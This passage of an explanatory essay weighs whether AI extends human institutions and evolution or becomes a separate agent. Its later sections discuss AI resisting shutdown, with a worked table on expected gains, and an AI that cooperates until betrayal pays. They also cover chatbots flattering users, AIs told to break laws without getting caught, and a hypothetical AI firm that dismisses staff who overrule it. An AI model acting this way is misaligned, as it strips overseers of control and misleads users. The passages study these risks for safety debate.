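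A second study of 152 groups, with two to five members each, produced almost the same factor. *c* had a correlation of 0.28 with performance on an architectural design task, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in performance. Groups tended to score higher on *c* when their members were good at reading emotions in photographs of eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking.

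Other researchers have had trouble finding *c*. Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, found no such factor in groups that worked together through computers, as much of a large company does. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by independent researchers to reproduce the factor had failed wholly or partly, while every attempt involving Woolley or her co-authors had succeeded. In their pooled results for 857 groups, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on later tasks. Members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.06 with that performance, which seems to favour Woolley, but only five samples had measured it, and earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation at 0.28.

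The original team replied with more data in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, *c*. The way a group worked together was the best predictor of *c*, followed by individual skill. The dispute continues. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites an independent team, Bates and Gupta, who found that individual intelligence explained much of *c*. *High-performing teams* describes another analysis in which a single factor appeared only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles.

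It is best not to build much on an effect that the original team finds and everyone else struggles to find. Even if *c* is real, it describes how groups differ from one another. Five-year-olds could also have a general factor without being cleverer than adults. None of the groups that Rowe and colleagues reviewed had more than six members, so the experiments reveal little about a company with 100,000. They do give Weyl some support on a practical point, since the way people talk to one another may affect what they can do together.

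### Rockets, chess and relativity

Companies are easier to compare with a superintelligence than markets are, because they have plans. *Are corporations superintelligent* says they far exceed any individual at work that people can split into human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places at once. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, takes a similar view in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. He is willing to call SpaceX superintelligent at rocket design because it designs better rockets than any single engineer could, but he points out that a calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic in the same sense.

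Some tasks can't be divided among many people. Miles argues that a company that had to win at a strategy game would hire the best player it could find and do about as well as that player. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* gives the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of people around the world who voted on each move over the internet. The world team played much better than most of its voters would have alone, partly because strong young players advised them, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Still, tens of thousands of people together played only about as well as one very good player.

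Companies are also slow. No number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to consult.

Insight may be even harder to get by adding people. *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity for the first time. A defender of institutions could reply that Einstein didn't do it alone. He needed a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had worked out about sixty years earlier, and his friend Marcel Grossmann had to point him to it. Society supplied these ideas, but every physicist in Europe had access to them, and hardly anyone was close to putting them together.

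Institutions also can't redesign the people who make them up. A company can retrain or replace its accountants, but it can't double their memory or make a thousand copies of its best engineer. Inventions such as writing and double-entry bookkeeping have greatly improved institutions, but only as fast as people could learn to use them. An AI developer can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, and can change the model itself by training it further.

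Finally, institutions depend on people's cooperation. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, which had armed police and soldiers ready. The security forces let them pass, and a year later the state no longer existed. This dependence is a weakness for an institution, but it is one of the best protections for the people who live under it. An AI made of software might have none of these limits, and if so, it would be odd to regard it as just another institution.

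### Large models as social technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, regard AI as the latest in this series but don't attribute minds to institutions. They argue that a large model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a way for people to use what other people know, like print, markets and bureaucracies. In their view, it isn't an intelligent agent or on its way to becoming one.

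Their explanation builds on Hayek's. A price compresses a lot of detail into one number, and an election result does something similar for opinions. These summaries are lossy, so nobody can recover the original from them. The can maker can't tell from the price of tin that a mine has flooded. They see a language model as a lossy summary of human writing that people can also rework, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application deals indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers whose ratings shaped the chatbot's answers.

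Summaries can do great harm by leaving out important information. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis began. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give older cases, including Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. It is difficult to call the state superintelligent when it acted as if there was plenty of food, although millions of villagers must have known how little they had to eat.

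Shalizi does not consider markets and bureaucracies intelligent, whereas Land treats capitalism as an AI and Weyl finds superintelligence in any large institution. Farrell's essay *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes a 2010 piece in which Shalizi argued that the Singularity, a transformation that science fiction expects from superhuman machines, had already happened in the form of the Industrial Revolution. It left behind vast markets and bureaucracies with a drive to expand, which Shalizi described as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Shalizi (2025) thinks much the same of language models, which he describes as a new form of information retrieval.

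Two groups of writers present AI as an extension of society but disagree about whether society is already superintelligent. If Weyl is right, humanity has had a superintelligence all along and AI adds to it, whereas Shalizi's view implies that a superintelligent AI would be the first superintelligence.

Farrell and colleagues also explain why these technologies have always needed people. Humans perceive a changing world, build models of it, revise them when the evidence changes, and invent new goals. Markets and libraries organise the results but can't do these things themselves. Farrell and colleagues grant that an artificial system might do them one day, but in March 2025 they thought that all existing systems were "very far" from doing so, and that making large models bigger wouldn't help.

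### Agents in place of people

Within a year, that judgement looked less secure. In February 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". A person usually still chooses the goal, but the agent runs a program, reads the error message, revises its explanation of what went wrong and tries again. It is acting on a small world and revising its model of that world, which Farrell and colleagues had counted among the distinctive abilities of people and other animals.

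Evans co-wrote the 2025 paper, but in a 2026 article he, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas describe AI agents as "minds" and expect there will eventually be trillions of them. They argue that intelligence has always grown through social organisation. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, so that the accounting system was in that sense more intelligent than he was. They expect an AI agent with a hard problem to copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

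In an earlier study, Evans and others described a society inside a single model. They reported that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work through hard problems by simulating an argument between different points of view. Encouraging the argument made the answers more accurate. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and similar habits appeared when researchers rewarded models only for correct answers.

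Evans and colleagues take the argument inside DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that reasoning is social. It may be, but no people take part in that argument. Sumer's accounts needed scribes because somebody had to write on the clay. But if a model can supply its own debating partners, intelligence can be social without people having any particular role in it.

It can be hard to tell how much of an AI society is really AI. Evans and colleagues see Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as a glimpse of the future. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls Moltbook's posts a uniquely messy source. Its author also couldn't rule out that some of the supposed agents in a discussion on a related site, which hosts papers by agents, were people pretending.

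Defenders of the social-technology view can respond to the rise of AI agents by pointing out that these agents learned from human writing and human ratings. But lawyers learn from these too, and they are still agents. Farrell and Shalizi add that even something close to artificial general intelligence would work with lossy summaries and do worse in unusual situations. But they also say that no organism can fully grasp its surroundings. One of their examples is a troop of macaques, which keeps a rough record of who could beat whom in a fight. Macaques are agents, so relying on lossy summaries doesn't make something a technology rather than an agent.

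Farrell and Shalizi's argument about government is stronger. The policy writer Dean Ball foresaw managers giving an order and millions of AI agents carrying it out at once, without the distortion that occurs when people pass it down. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials do much more than follow orders. In the 1930s, the US agency that ran public works had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately, and no calculation can settle how much one is worth against the other. Lower-level officials also know local facts that their superiors don't. AI agents, however capable, wouldn't remove the need for such choices, though they might be the ones making them.

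The best answer comes from Evans and colleagues, who compare a society of agents to a courtroom. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. They want similar roles for AI, so that a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring program for bias. An agent could then be part of a social technology, just as a clerk is both a person and part of a bureaucracy. The same description would fit large teams of agents. But a role that any competent occupant can fill doesn't need a human, and a court would have the same structure if AIs filled every role. Evans and colleagues say that humans remain in the loop, but their theory of institutions doesn't require this.

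## Whether humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual

People and AI in the same institution are bound only loosely, much less tightly than the cells of an oak. A cell in the trunk can't leave and live by itself, and its genes are passed on only if the tree makes acorns. If people and AI depended on each other like this, neither could have descendants without the other, and AI couldn't simply succeed humanity. Such dependence is the strictest biological test of the continuation view.

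Such bonds arose in the transitions in individuality that Carmel compared with human history. Genes that once copied themselves separately became linked on chromosomes, which a cell copies as a unit. Two very different microbes merged into the first complex cell, the ancestor of every animal, plant and fungus. Later, some single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Each time, things that had reproduced separately became parts of something larger that reproduced as a whole.

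For natural selection to act on wholes, they must differ from one another, their offspring must resemble them, and the differences must affect how many offspring they leave. Biologists call these variation, heredity and differential reproduction. Honeybee colonies meet all three requirements. Colonies that store more honey are more likely to survive the winter and send out a swarm, and the new colony resembles the old one because their queens are closely related. Forest fires differ in size and their sparks start new fires, but they lack heredity because the size of a new fire depends on the wind and the trees it meets, and hardly at all on the fire it came from.

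### Why a beehive is the wrong model

A transition is fraternal when relatives join, as the cells of a body do, and egalitarian when unrelated partners join, as the two microbes did. Relatives have little conflict because they share so many genes, but they still need a way to reproduce as a group. Unrelated partners can each already reproduce, but they need a way to keep the offspring of one with the offspring of the other. The partners in an egalitarian transition can still end up very unequal.

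The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks people are very unlikely to go through a fraternal transition. Human societies differ, and one may replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. The greys spread, but no squirrel population produced a new population the way a hive produces a new hive.

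He also imagines a state that forces selection to act on groups. It would assign everyone to a group, ban marriage and migration between groups, split each group that met some target in two, and use the new groups to replace those that failed. Selection would act on groups only as long as somebody enforced the rules, because individuals would gain by breaking them. For much the same reason, Heylighen and Campbell denied that humanity was a superorganism.

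Other biologists are less sure that a human transition is out of reach. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue containing Rainey's paper, presents that paper alongside two rival proposals. Carmel suggests that whole societies are slowly turning into crude organisms. Andersson and Czárán suggest that a closed band of people and its culture became a unit more than half a million years ago. The introduction calls this line of enquiry "more speculative" than the rest of the issue.

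People and AI are about as unrelated as two partners could be, so Rainey looks for an egalitarian transition between them.

### Sixty wells of bacteria

Any such theory has a chicken-and-egg problem. Natural selection can build complicated abilities such as reproducing as a whole, but it can't act on wholes until they reproduce. Rainey proposes that the environment can at first cause wholes to reproduce, which he calls ecological scaffolding.

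His example is a pond full of single-celled microbes that need oxygen from the surface. They can stay there only by clinging to reeds, where each founding cell grows into a floating mat. A mat eventually becomes too heavy and sinks, and a cell from a mat on another reed colonises the empty reed. The new mat resembles the one its founder came from. Mats are now born, die and resemble their parents, although the microbes haven't evolved any ability to make this happen. Mats whose cells make them last longer leave more offspring, so selection starts to favour cells that are good for their mat.

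Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of one bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. An even mixture looks yellow. The researchers filled 60 wells with such mixtures. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of these communities and started two new ones from each of the other 30, using samples of about 100 cells. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest communities instead, yellow ones persisted.

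Selection on a whole can therefore overcome selection among its parts. The experiment didn't show the two strains becoming dependent on each other, but Rainey expects this based on mathematical models. In those models, communities evolve ways to correct a bad starting mixture, and they continue to resemble their parent communities even after outside selection stops.

Rainey thinks a law could provide the scaffold for people and AI to become one evolutionary individual. Everyone would have to own an AI device, and each child's device would start with a copy of what the parents' devices had learned. Natural selection could then act on pairs of people and devices, because the pairs would vary, children would inherit both halves, and some pairs would have more children than others. AI wouldn't have to enter anyone's DNA. Parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions on them.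 Rainey called transitions of this kind "imminently realizable".

They would be slow, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all mothers have an AI assistant whose users average 2.2 children, and the other half have one whose users average 2.0. A generation lasts about 27 years. Each child inherits its mother's assistant, but in two of the cases below, some or all of the children swap it for a random one from a shop that stocks both kinds equally. The table shows the share of people who have the assistant whose users average more children.

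| Generations | Years | All children keep it | Half swap it | All swap it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27 | 52.4% | 51.2% | 50% |
| 5 | 135 | 61.7% | 52.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 270 | 72.2% | 52.4% | 50% |

An advantage of 10 per cent is very large by evolutionary standards, yet it takes centuries to make much difference. If half the children swap assistants, the share never rises above 52.4 per cent. The same two assistants also won't stay on sale for 270 years. OpenAI released ChatGPT about four years ago and has already replaced the model behind it several times. A family could pass on its records and preferences instead, but each new model might use them differently.

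The bacterial experiment completed its 35 rounds in 70 days, while 35 human generations would take about 945 years. Rainey dismissed his scheme for breeding groups partly because he couldn't see how anyone would keep enforcing it. His law about devices has the same enforcement problem, unless people and AI soon become so dependent on each other that they no longer need the law.

He expects this to happen quickly. He considers the objection that AI is only another tool, like a hammer, which also affects how people live and changes as people use it. He replies that a hammer barely responds to its user, whereas AI learns from people and influences them as it does so. That is a real difference, but people can become dependent on something within a few years without any change in what natural selection acts on. They have relied on cooked food for so long that their teeth and guts are small for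 an ape, yet nobody regards a cook and a stove as one organism. *Becoming human in the age of AI* argues that the adaptability that took *Homo sapiens* to every continent will also shape how people evolve alongside AI. If so, people might adapt to AI as they did to cooking and remain separate from it.

Rainey worries that a government or religious group could tamper with what children inherit. A government that gave every child the same loyal AI assistant would gain a great deal of power. But it would also remove the variation that selection requires, so the resulting society, though frightening, would not be a new evolutionary individual.

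### A part that the lineage makes itself

In 2025, Rainey and Michael Hochberg, a biologist at the University of Montpellier, published a different scenario in *PNAS*, in which a single AI runs through the whole of society instead of each family having its own device. Their opening paragraphs, reprinted in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025), describe the system as "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". It would advise people, mediate between them and rewrite its own code in response to what happened.

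Rainey and Hochberg think early signs of humans and AI becoming one evolutionary individual are visible, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). AI influences whom people date and which careers are open to them, and people train AI that then changes their behaviour. They also increasingly rely on it to remember and decide. Eventually, AI might handle information while people supply energy and children.

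It is hard to see how selection could act on a combined human-AI system. If there were only one, it would have no rivals, and if it didn't replicate, it would have no offspring. In Bownds's reading, cultures already compete, and each might combine with its own AI and compete faster. These combined systems would have rivals, but they would still spread by displacing one another rather than by reproducing.

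The two biologists also saw a flaw in their comparison with the complex cell. The two microbes had reproduced independently before they merged, whereas AI comes from within human society (quoted in C C, 2025, a forum post of the same title). Rainey (2026) later took up this difference in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces the new part from within itself and then includes it in what parents pass to their offspring.

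Lineages produce new things all the time. A cell may duplicate a gene, and the spare copy can take on a new job. People invented tools and languages, which changed human evolution. None of these created a new individual, because the spare gene still belonged to the same organism, and the tools and languages depended on people to persist. Rainey thinks biologists could easily miss an exception, because something that later becomes part of an organism would look like an ordinary product at first.

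In one of three routes Rainey describes, AI might persist without reproducing, as in his 2025 scenario with Hochberg. He puts today's language models in this category. Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, which resembles Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that animals pass on what they acquire during their lives. Suppose one matchmaking system introduced most of a country's couples for a century. It would influence who had children together, and people might evolve in response. But the system would not produce new systems alongside the couples' children, so there would be no line of human–AI pairs for selection to act on. Even if the authorities allowed people to have children only in combination with a particular AI, Rainey would call this a boundary case. By the standards of his 2026 paper, then, the 2025 scenario doesn't produce a new individual without some further step.

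AI systems might instead form lineages of their own, with offspring that varied and competed. They could then join with people much as the two microbes joined, and the pair could become a new individual if the partners became reliably coupled. The danger is that a partner able to reproduce alone may also evolve interests of its own. Both sides would need ways to punish cheating or find another partner.

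AI might also pass from parents to children, as under the law about devices. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate, because the human-AI pair itself would have offspring from the beginning. Inheritance also has a built-in safeguard against harm. Aphids, for example, inherit certain bacteria from their mothers, and these bacteria make nutrients the aphids need. If the bacteria harmed their host, they would lose their only route to the next generation. A flu virus, by contrast, can prosper while making people ill, because it spreads between strangers.

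Software spreads much more like flu, since anyone can send a copy to a stranger in seconds. An assistant that encouraged its user to recommend it to friends would spread faster than one passed only from parents to children. Keeping AI within families would require strict control over copying, which record companies and film studios have tried for decades to get for songs and films, without success.

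### Companies with offspring

Companies could evolve without waiting for human generations to pass. They already vary and compete, but Rainey points out that they don't ordinarily reproduce. He suggests that AI could change this by storing a company's routines, knowledge and training methods in a form that someone could copy elsewhere.

A hypothetical company in Leeds manages rented flats using an AI that sets rents, chooses plumbers and trains new staff. The owners copy the AI to Bristol, where it hires a dozen local people and teaches them the job. The Bristol company then adopts a new routine of dismissing employees who often overrule the AI, and the companies it founds in Cardiff and Exeter inherit that routine.

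Suppose this makes the company easier to copy, because its success no longer depends on the judgement of particular people. Every two years, each company with the routine leaves three descendants, and each company without it leaves two. If the two kinds start equally common, about 88 per cent of companies will have the routine after ten years, even if tenants are no better off. Rainey expects competition to favour the companies that copy themselves most reliably, and he thinks they would choose, train and keep people who comply with the AI.

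Schönfeldt develops the same idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. Schönfeldt argues that most organisations don't replicate regularly because it costs too much to train people and transfer a structure, but AI agents could copy their own code and bring the structure with them. Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary, and they come from theory rather than a study of actual companies. They also aren't independent support for Rainey, because Rainey thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about how businesses might reproduce.

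McDonald's already copies its routines into new restaurants. If one restaurant discovers a better way to fry chips, head office decides whether to adopt it and can then change the instructions for all of them. The restaurant doesn't found others that inherit its method, so the restaurants are more like parts of one growing body than like parents and offspring. AI could easily work the same way, with one supplier updating every customer's system overnight. The Bristol company would have its own lineage only if it could keep its changes and pass them on.

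The bigger difficulty is that the people in the example don't descend from anyone in Leeds. The Bristol company hires strangers, and their children may work anywhere. In 2023, Rainey applied a strict rule to human gut bacteria, under which they would form an evolutionary unit with people if mothers passed them to babies and none arrived later. Employees fail this rule completely. The AI and the routines would have ancestors, but each new company would have to recruit its people afresh. It could replace them with machines without breaking its line of descent. The company might become an evolutionary individual, but this would do little to secure a place for people in it.

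### A tumour or a mitochondrion

Rainey uses cancer to show that a part can escape from the organism that produced it. Most tumours die with their host, but in a few, selection has favoured cells that survive the move to a new animal. One such cancer began in a single dog thousands of years ago and still passes between dogs, mainly when they mate. Tasmanian devils spread another when they bite each other's faces, and some shellfish also have contagious cancers. These tumours evolve separately from the animals they infect, in ways that benefit the tumours and harm the animals.

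The dog tumour is the nearest biological equivalent of the successor view. It came from a dog's own body, but its survival no longer depends on any particular dog. It still can't live without dogs, so if it killed them all it would die too. AI that needed people to run power stations and repair computers would depend on them in the same way. Cancer is a poor guide to AI that could maintain its own hardware, because no tumour has ever become able to live without a host.

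The mitochondrion, the part of a complex cell that releases energy from food, descends from a bacterium, one of the two microbes that merged. Its free-living relatives have thousands of genes, but a human mitochondrion has only 37 and can't survive outside the cell. The other microbe, an archaeon, gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes and controls the rest of the cell. Earlier genetic studies fitted this division of labour. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* recounts that they found genes from archaea mainly in the systems that copy and read genetic information. The paper itself argues that archaea made the dominant contribution to the complex cell as a whole.

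Experiments with bacteria have also produced something between these two outcomes. Mutant cells that live off a group without contributing to it resemble a simple cancer. Under the right conditions, though, these cells can take over the group's reproduction by leaving to found new groups, much as eggs and sperm give rise to new animals.

Rainey concludes that creating AI does not entitle people to the controlling position. If selection acted on humans and AI together, it would be "indifferent to the origins of its parts" and would favour whichever arrangement left more descendants. AI might be better at coordinating information, and people could end up like mitochondria, in "an essential but subordinate role".

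The principle is sound, but the example of the mitochondrion doesn't show whether humans or AI would lose control. On the usual account, the archaeon was the host, the bacterium moved in, and the host kept control. If society is the host and AI the newcomer, this suggests that AI would be the mitochondrion. But mitochondria supply their host with energy, and people already supply AI with its energy, which suggests that people would be the mitochondrion. The comparison is also imperfect because people made AI, while neither microbe made the other.

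Hochberg is more relaxed about the loss of independence. In the Max Planck release, he calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because past transitions led to more complex and stable forms of life. But that stability belonged to the new whole, and people, unlike mitochondria as far as anyone knows, might mind losing their independence very much. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) is more cautious. It reports that Rainey and Hochberg find it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive and want people to keep their agency while steering it.

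### Whether designed systems reproduce

Rainey admits that it isn't clear what would count as reproduction in something people design. A company can run copies of one model on ten thousand chips, but selection can't act on them if they are all identical. A new version differs from the last one but has no obvious parents, because its engineers may have taken code from the previous version, a training method from a rival's paper and text from most of the web.

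The engineer Lee (2020) argues in *The Coevolution* that design and evolution are more alike than they look. He used to regard his software as his own creation, but came to see each program as a small change to an enormous body of other people's work. He rejects "digital creationism", his term for the belief that every feature of a technology comes from somebody's deliberate decision. Like Butler, he thinks something like natural selection acts on technologies. He thinks people supply the mutations, and the technologies that survive shape the people who will modify them next.

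Evolution can occur through deliberate choice, as it does when breeders select dogs for the traits they want. But a breeder can't give a dog a bird's wings, whereas an engineer can quickly copy a feature from one product to an unrelated one. A useful feature can therefore survive the failure of the product it came from, which makes the success of any one lineage matter less. Bacteria also pick up genes from distant relatives, so this is a difference of degree, though a large one. Lee's account describes well how technology changes, but it doesn't require people and technology to reproduce together, which they would have to do to become a new individual.

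Humans and AI could also evolve apart. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, compares the rise of AI to one species splitting into two, as information once held mostly in brains moves into its own environment. Sherwin thinks this might do little harm if both sides behave intelligently, because very different environments suit them. But both need electricity and water, and the American towns that voted against data centres were worried about these resources.

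In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks whether Rainey and Hochberg's human-AI individual would have a mind. Shi presents the question as a supplement to their theory, but it matters a great deal to anyone who expects that individual to be a superintelligence. An oak is an evolutionary individual but doesn't think. Humans and AI could likewise reproduce as a unit without having a shared mind, or they could think together without having joint offspring.

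Shi distinguishes five levels of integration, from using AI as a removable tool to sharing one system of memory and thought with it. Someone who can't find the way home without a navigation app depends on it heavily, but the app is still an external support. At the highest level, the person's recollections would update the AI's records, and those records would change what the person later remembered or inferred. The two would also use their shared memories for many kinds of task, and the person could still correct mistakes. Shi lists the weaker forms as common, emerging or possible, and the strongest as "not established".

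Empirical work has hardly started. In the talk abstract *The Science of an Evolutionary Transition in Humans* (2026), Waring complains that research on human transitions in general suffers from vague definitions and conflicting conclusions. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's latest paper "does not predict that this will happen", which is much more guarded than "imminently realizable". The institute announced a workshop on the subject for November 2026 in Plön, Germany, where Rainey works, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

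A separate group met at the Santa Fe Institute in September, with Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas among its organisers. According to the institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, Evans called the merging of organisms "a promising way of thinking" about AI, and the group plans a position paper. Google, where Agüera y Arcas works, paid for part of the meeting. An AI company has an interest in presenting its products as partners in a merger, so people without that interest will need to check the paper's arguments.

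One question in ProSocial World's research programme *Evolving AI* is what evidence would show that a new kind of individual is emerging. The biologist Daniel McShea suggested one sign in the same journal issue as Rainey's 2023 paper. When cells become parts of a larger organism, they tend to get simpler, as the mitochondrion did, because selection no longer maintains functions that the larger organism can perform for them. McShea was writing about human societies, and he saw little evidence that people had become simpler in this way. A comparable sign for humans and AI would be that people could no longer grow up or raise children without an AI they had inherited.

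People who live without AI can clearly still have descendants. The Amish, who avoid most modern technology, have about six children per family, and their numbers double roughly every twenty years. South Korea, one of the most computerised countries, has fewer than one child per woman. AI didn't cause this gap, which existed before chatbots.

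## Why AI might be a separate agent

On the successor view, AI could eventually manage without people, as people still can without AI, and it would have its own aims. People can hold this view whether or not they think such an outcome would be good. Many of the arguments for it were made before chatbots, when nobody could test them on a capable AI, so they mainly concern what is possible.

### Any aim at any level of intelligence

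Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. On this view, a superintelligence need not be wise or kind, though it is natural to expect it to be, because people tend to hope that these qualities go together with intelligence.

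Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on any other day. This preference may well be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning around it, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

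Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood morality would want to act on it, and a superintelligence ought to understand it better than anyone. Bostrom answers that a machine could plan brilliantly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. His answer is less convincing if a superintelligence must, by definition, outperform people in nearly every field, since ethics is one of them. But it could be excellent at ethics as a subject without wanting to act morally.

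The thesis leaves open which aims are likely. Bostrom guessed that it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal was calculating pi than one with human values. So far, developers have instead started by training models to predict human writing, which is full of human concerns. Bostrom allows that software copied from a human brain might inherit that brain's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. People who see AI as a continuation of humanity can hope that it also inherits human motives from writing, if less strongly. But human writing reflects dishonest and cruel motives as well as caring ones.

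### Reasons to stay switched on

Some of an AI's behavior might be predictable even if its final goal is unknown. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more computers. Better technology and greater intelligence would usually help too.

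Suppose, with invented numbers, that this AI calculates a trillion decimals a year and its operators plan to switch it off after one year. If it resists, it has a one-in-five chance of running for ten years and a four-in-five chance that the operators notice and switch it off before it has calculated anything. The table shows the expected number of decimals, in trillions, that would count towards each of two aims.

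| Aim | Accept the shutdown | Resist it |
|---|---|---|
| As many decimals as possible | 1 | 2 |
| As many as possible in the first year | 1 | 0.2 |

The AI does better by resisting shutdown if it has the open-ended aim, and by accepting shutdown if it has the limited one. But if the operators had enough control that resistance had less than a one-in-ten chance of success, the AI would do better to accept with either aim. Bostrom warns that an AI might cooperate with people only until turning on them would serve its aim better, so good behaviour by a weak AI is poor evidence of what a strong one would do.

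Even an AI with a limited goal can be dangerous. If it had to make 32 paperclips, it might keep acquiring resources to check that there were 32, if it lost nothing by doing so. But the thesis has exceptions, several of which Bostrom lists himself. An agent without an easy way to get more resources may not try, and one with strong rivals might even change its final goal so that they could trust it to keep a bargain. More intelligence doesn't always help, either. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

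The case for AI as a separate agent is strongest for a singleton with an open-ended aim and weakest for a program that answers one question and stops. Such a singleton wouldn't have to hate people to harm them. Bostrom notes that people might be threats to it and are certainly made of useful matter. It would treat human society as part of its surroundings, so it would not be a later stage of that society.

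### What training leaves open

Developers could avoid this danger if they could choose an AI's aims, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that didn't care about people would use the world's resources for its own ends, and "we tend to die as a side effect".

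The argument that AI might be a separate agent rests on how training works. A model is an enormous set of numbers, and training adjusts them a little at a time to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score depends on what the model does, and nobody writes an aim into the model. Two models with different aims will get the same score if they behave the same way in training.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, compares this to the evolution of squirrels. Squirrels with an urge to hide nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so the urge spread, though squirrels probably don't know why they do it. People similarly evolved a taste for sugar, which was a good guide to nourishing food until they learned to make sweets. Yudkowsky and Soares think something like this has already happened to chatbots. The training data fitted "help the user" and "get the user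 to say you helped" equally well. Training often rewarded models for flattering users, and some kept flattering people who were losing touch with reality.

A simple experiment supports them. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they then moved the coin, the AI often ran straight past it to the end. It had learned to play the game well, but it had learned to seek the right-hand end instead of the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places in even a small share of the training levels, the AI made this mistake much less often.

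That second result is a reason to doubt the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Evolution had no foresight and no way to check its results, whereas developers can test a model in unusual situations and retrain it. Dog breeders have never been able to inspect a dog's aims, yet most dogs are safe to live with. But a breeder can get rid of a dog that bites, and developers might not be able to get rid of a dangerous superintelligence. They would also have to test it before it was able to do serious harm, when it might have a reason to behave well whatever its aims were.

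If training left an AI with harmless but peculiar aims, it would still be a separate agent, because the aims would be its own.

### Competition and copies

Developers who succeed in giving AI good aims might still lose to competitors who didn't try. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armies would spread the AI systems that are best at getting themselves copied. His conditions are looser than the ones Rainey applies to humans and AI, because new systems only have to resemble earlier ones, not be their offspring. A company that imitates a rival's successful AI therefore helps pass on that AI's traits.

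Suppose one company forbids its AI to break the law, and another only tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus some things that are profitable but illegal. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls such an AI selfish, meaning that it spreads at the expense of others, regardless of its intentions. He thinks millions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, so selfish traits could spread quickly.

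His example leaves out what happens when the second AI is caught. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer over the decades, partly because crashes are public and regulators can ground aircraft. Selection favours traits that succeed in their environment, and AI's environment still consists largely of people, who can refuse to buy a product or sue its maker.

Hendrycks's stronger argument is that AI might eventually not need anyone, while even selfish people need others. He grants that AI systems might at first include people in their decisions, because a varied group often judges better than one expert. But he says that once AI surpassed people in every kind of thinking, including them would help no more than adding toddlers to a jury.

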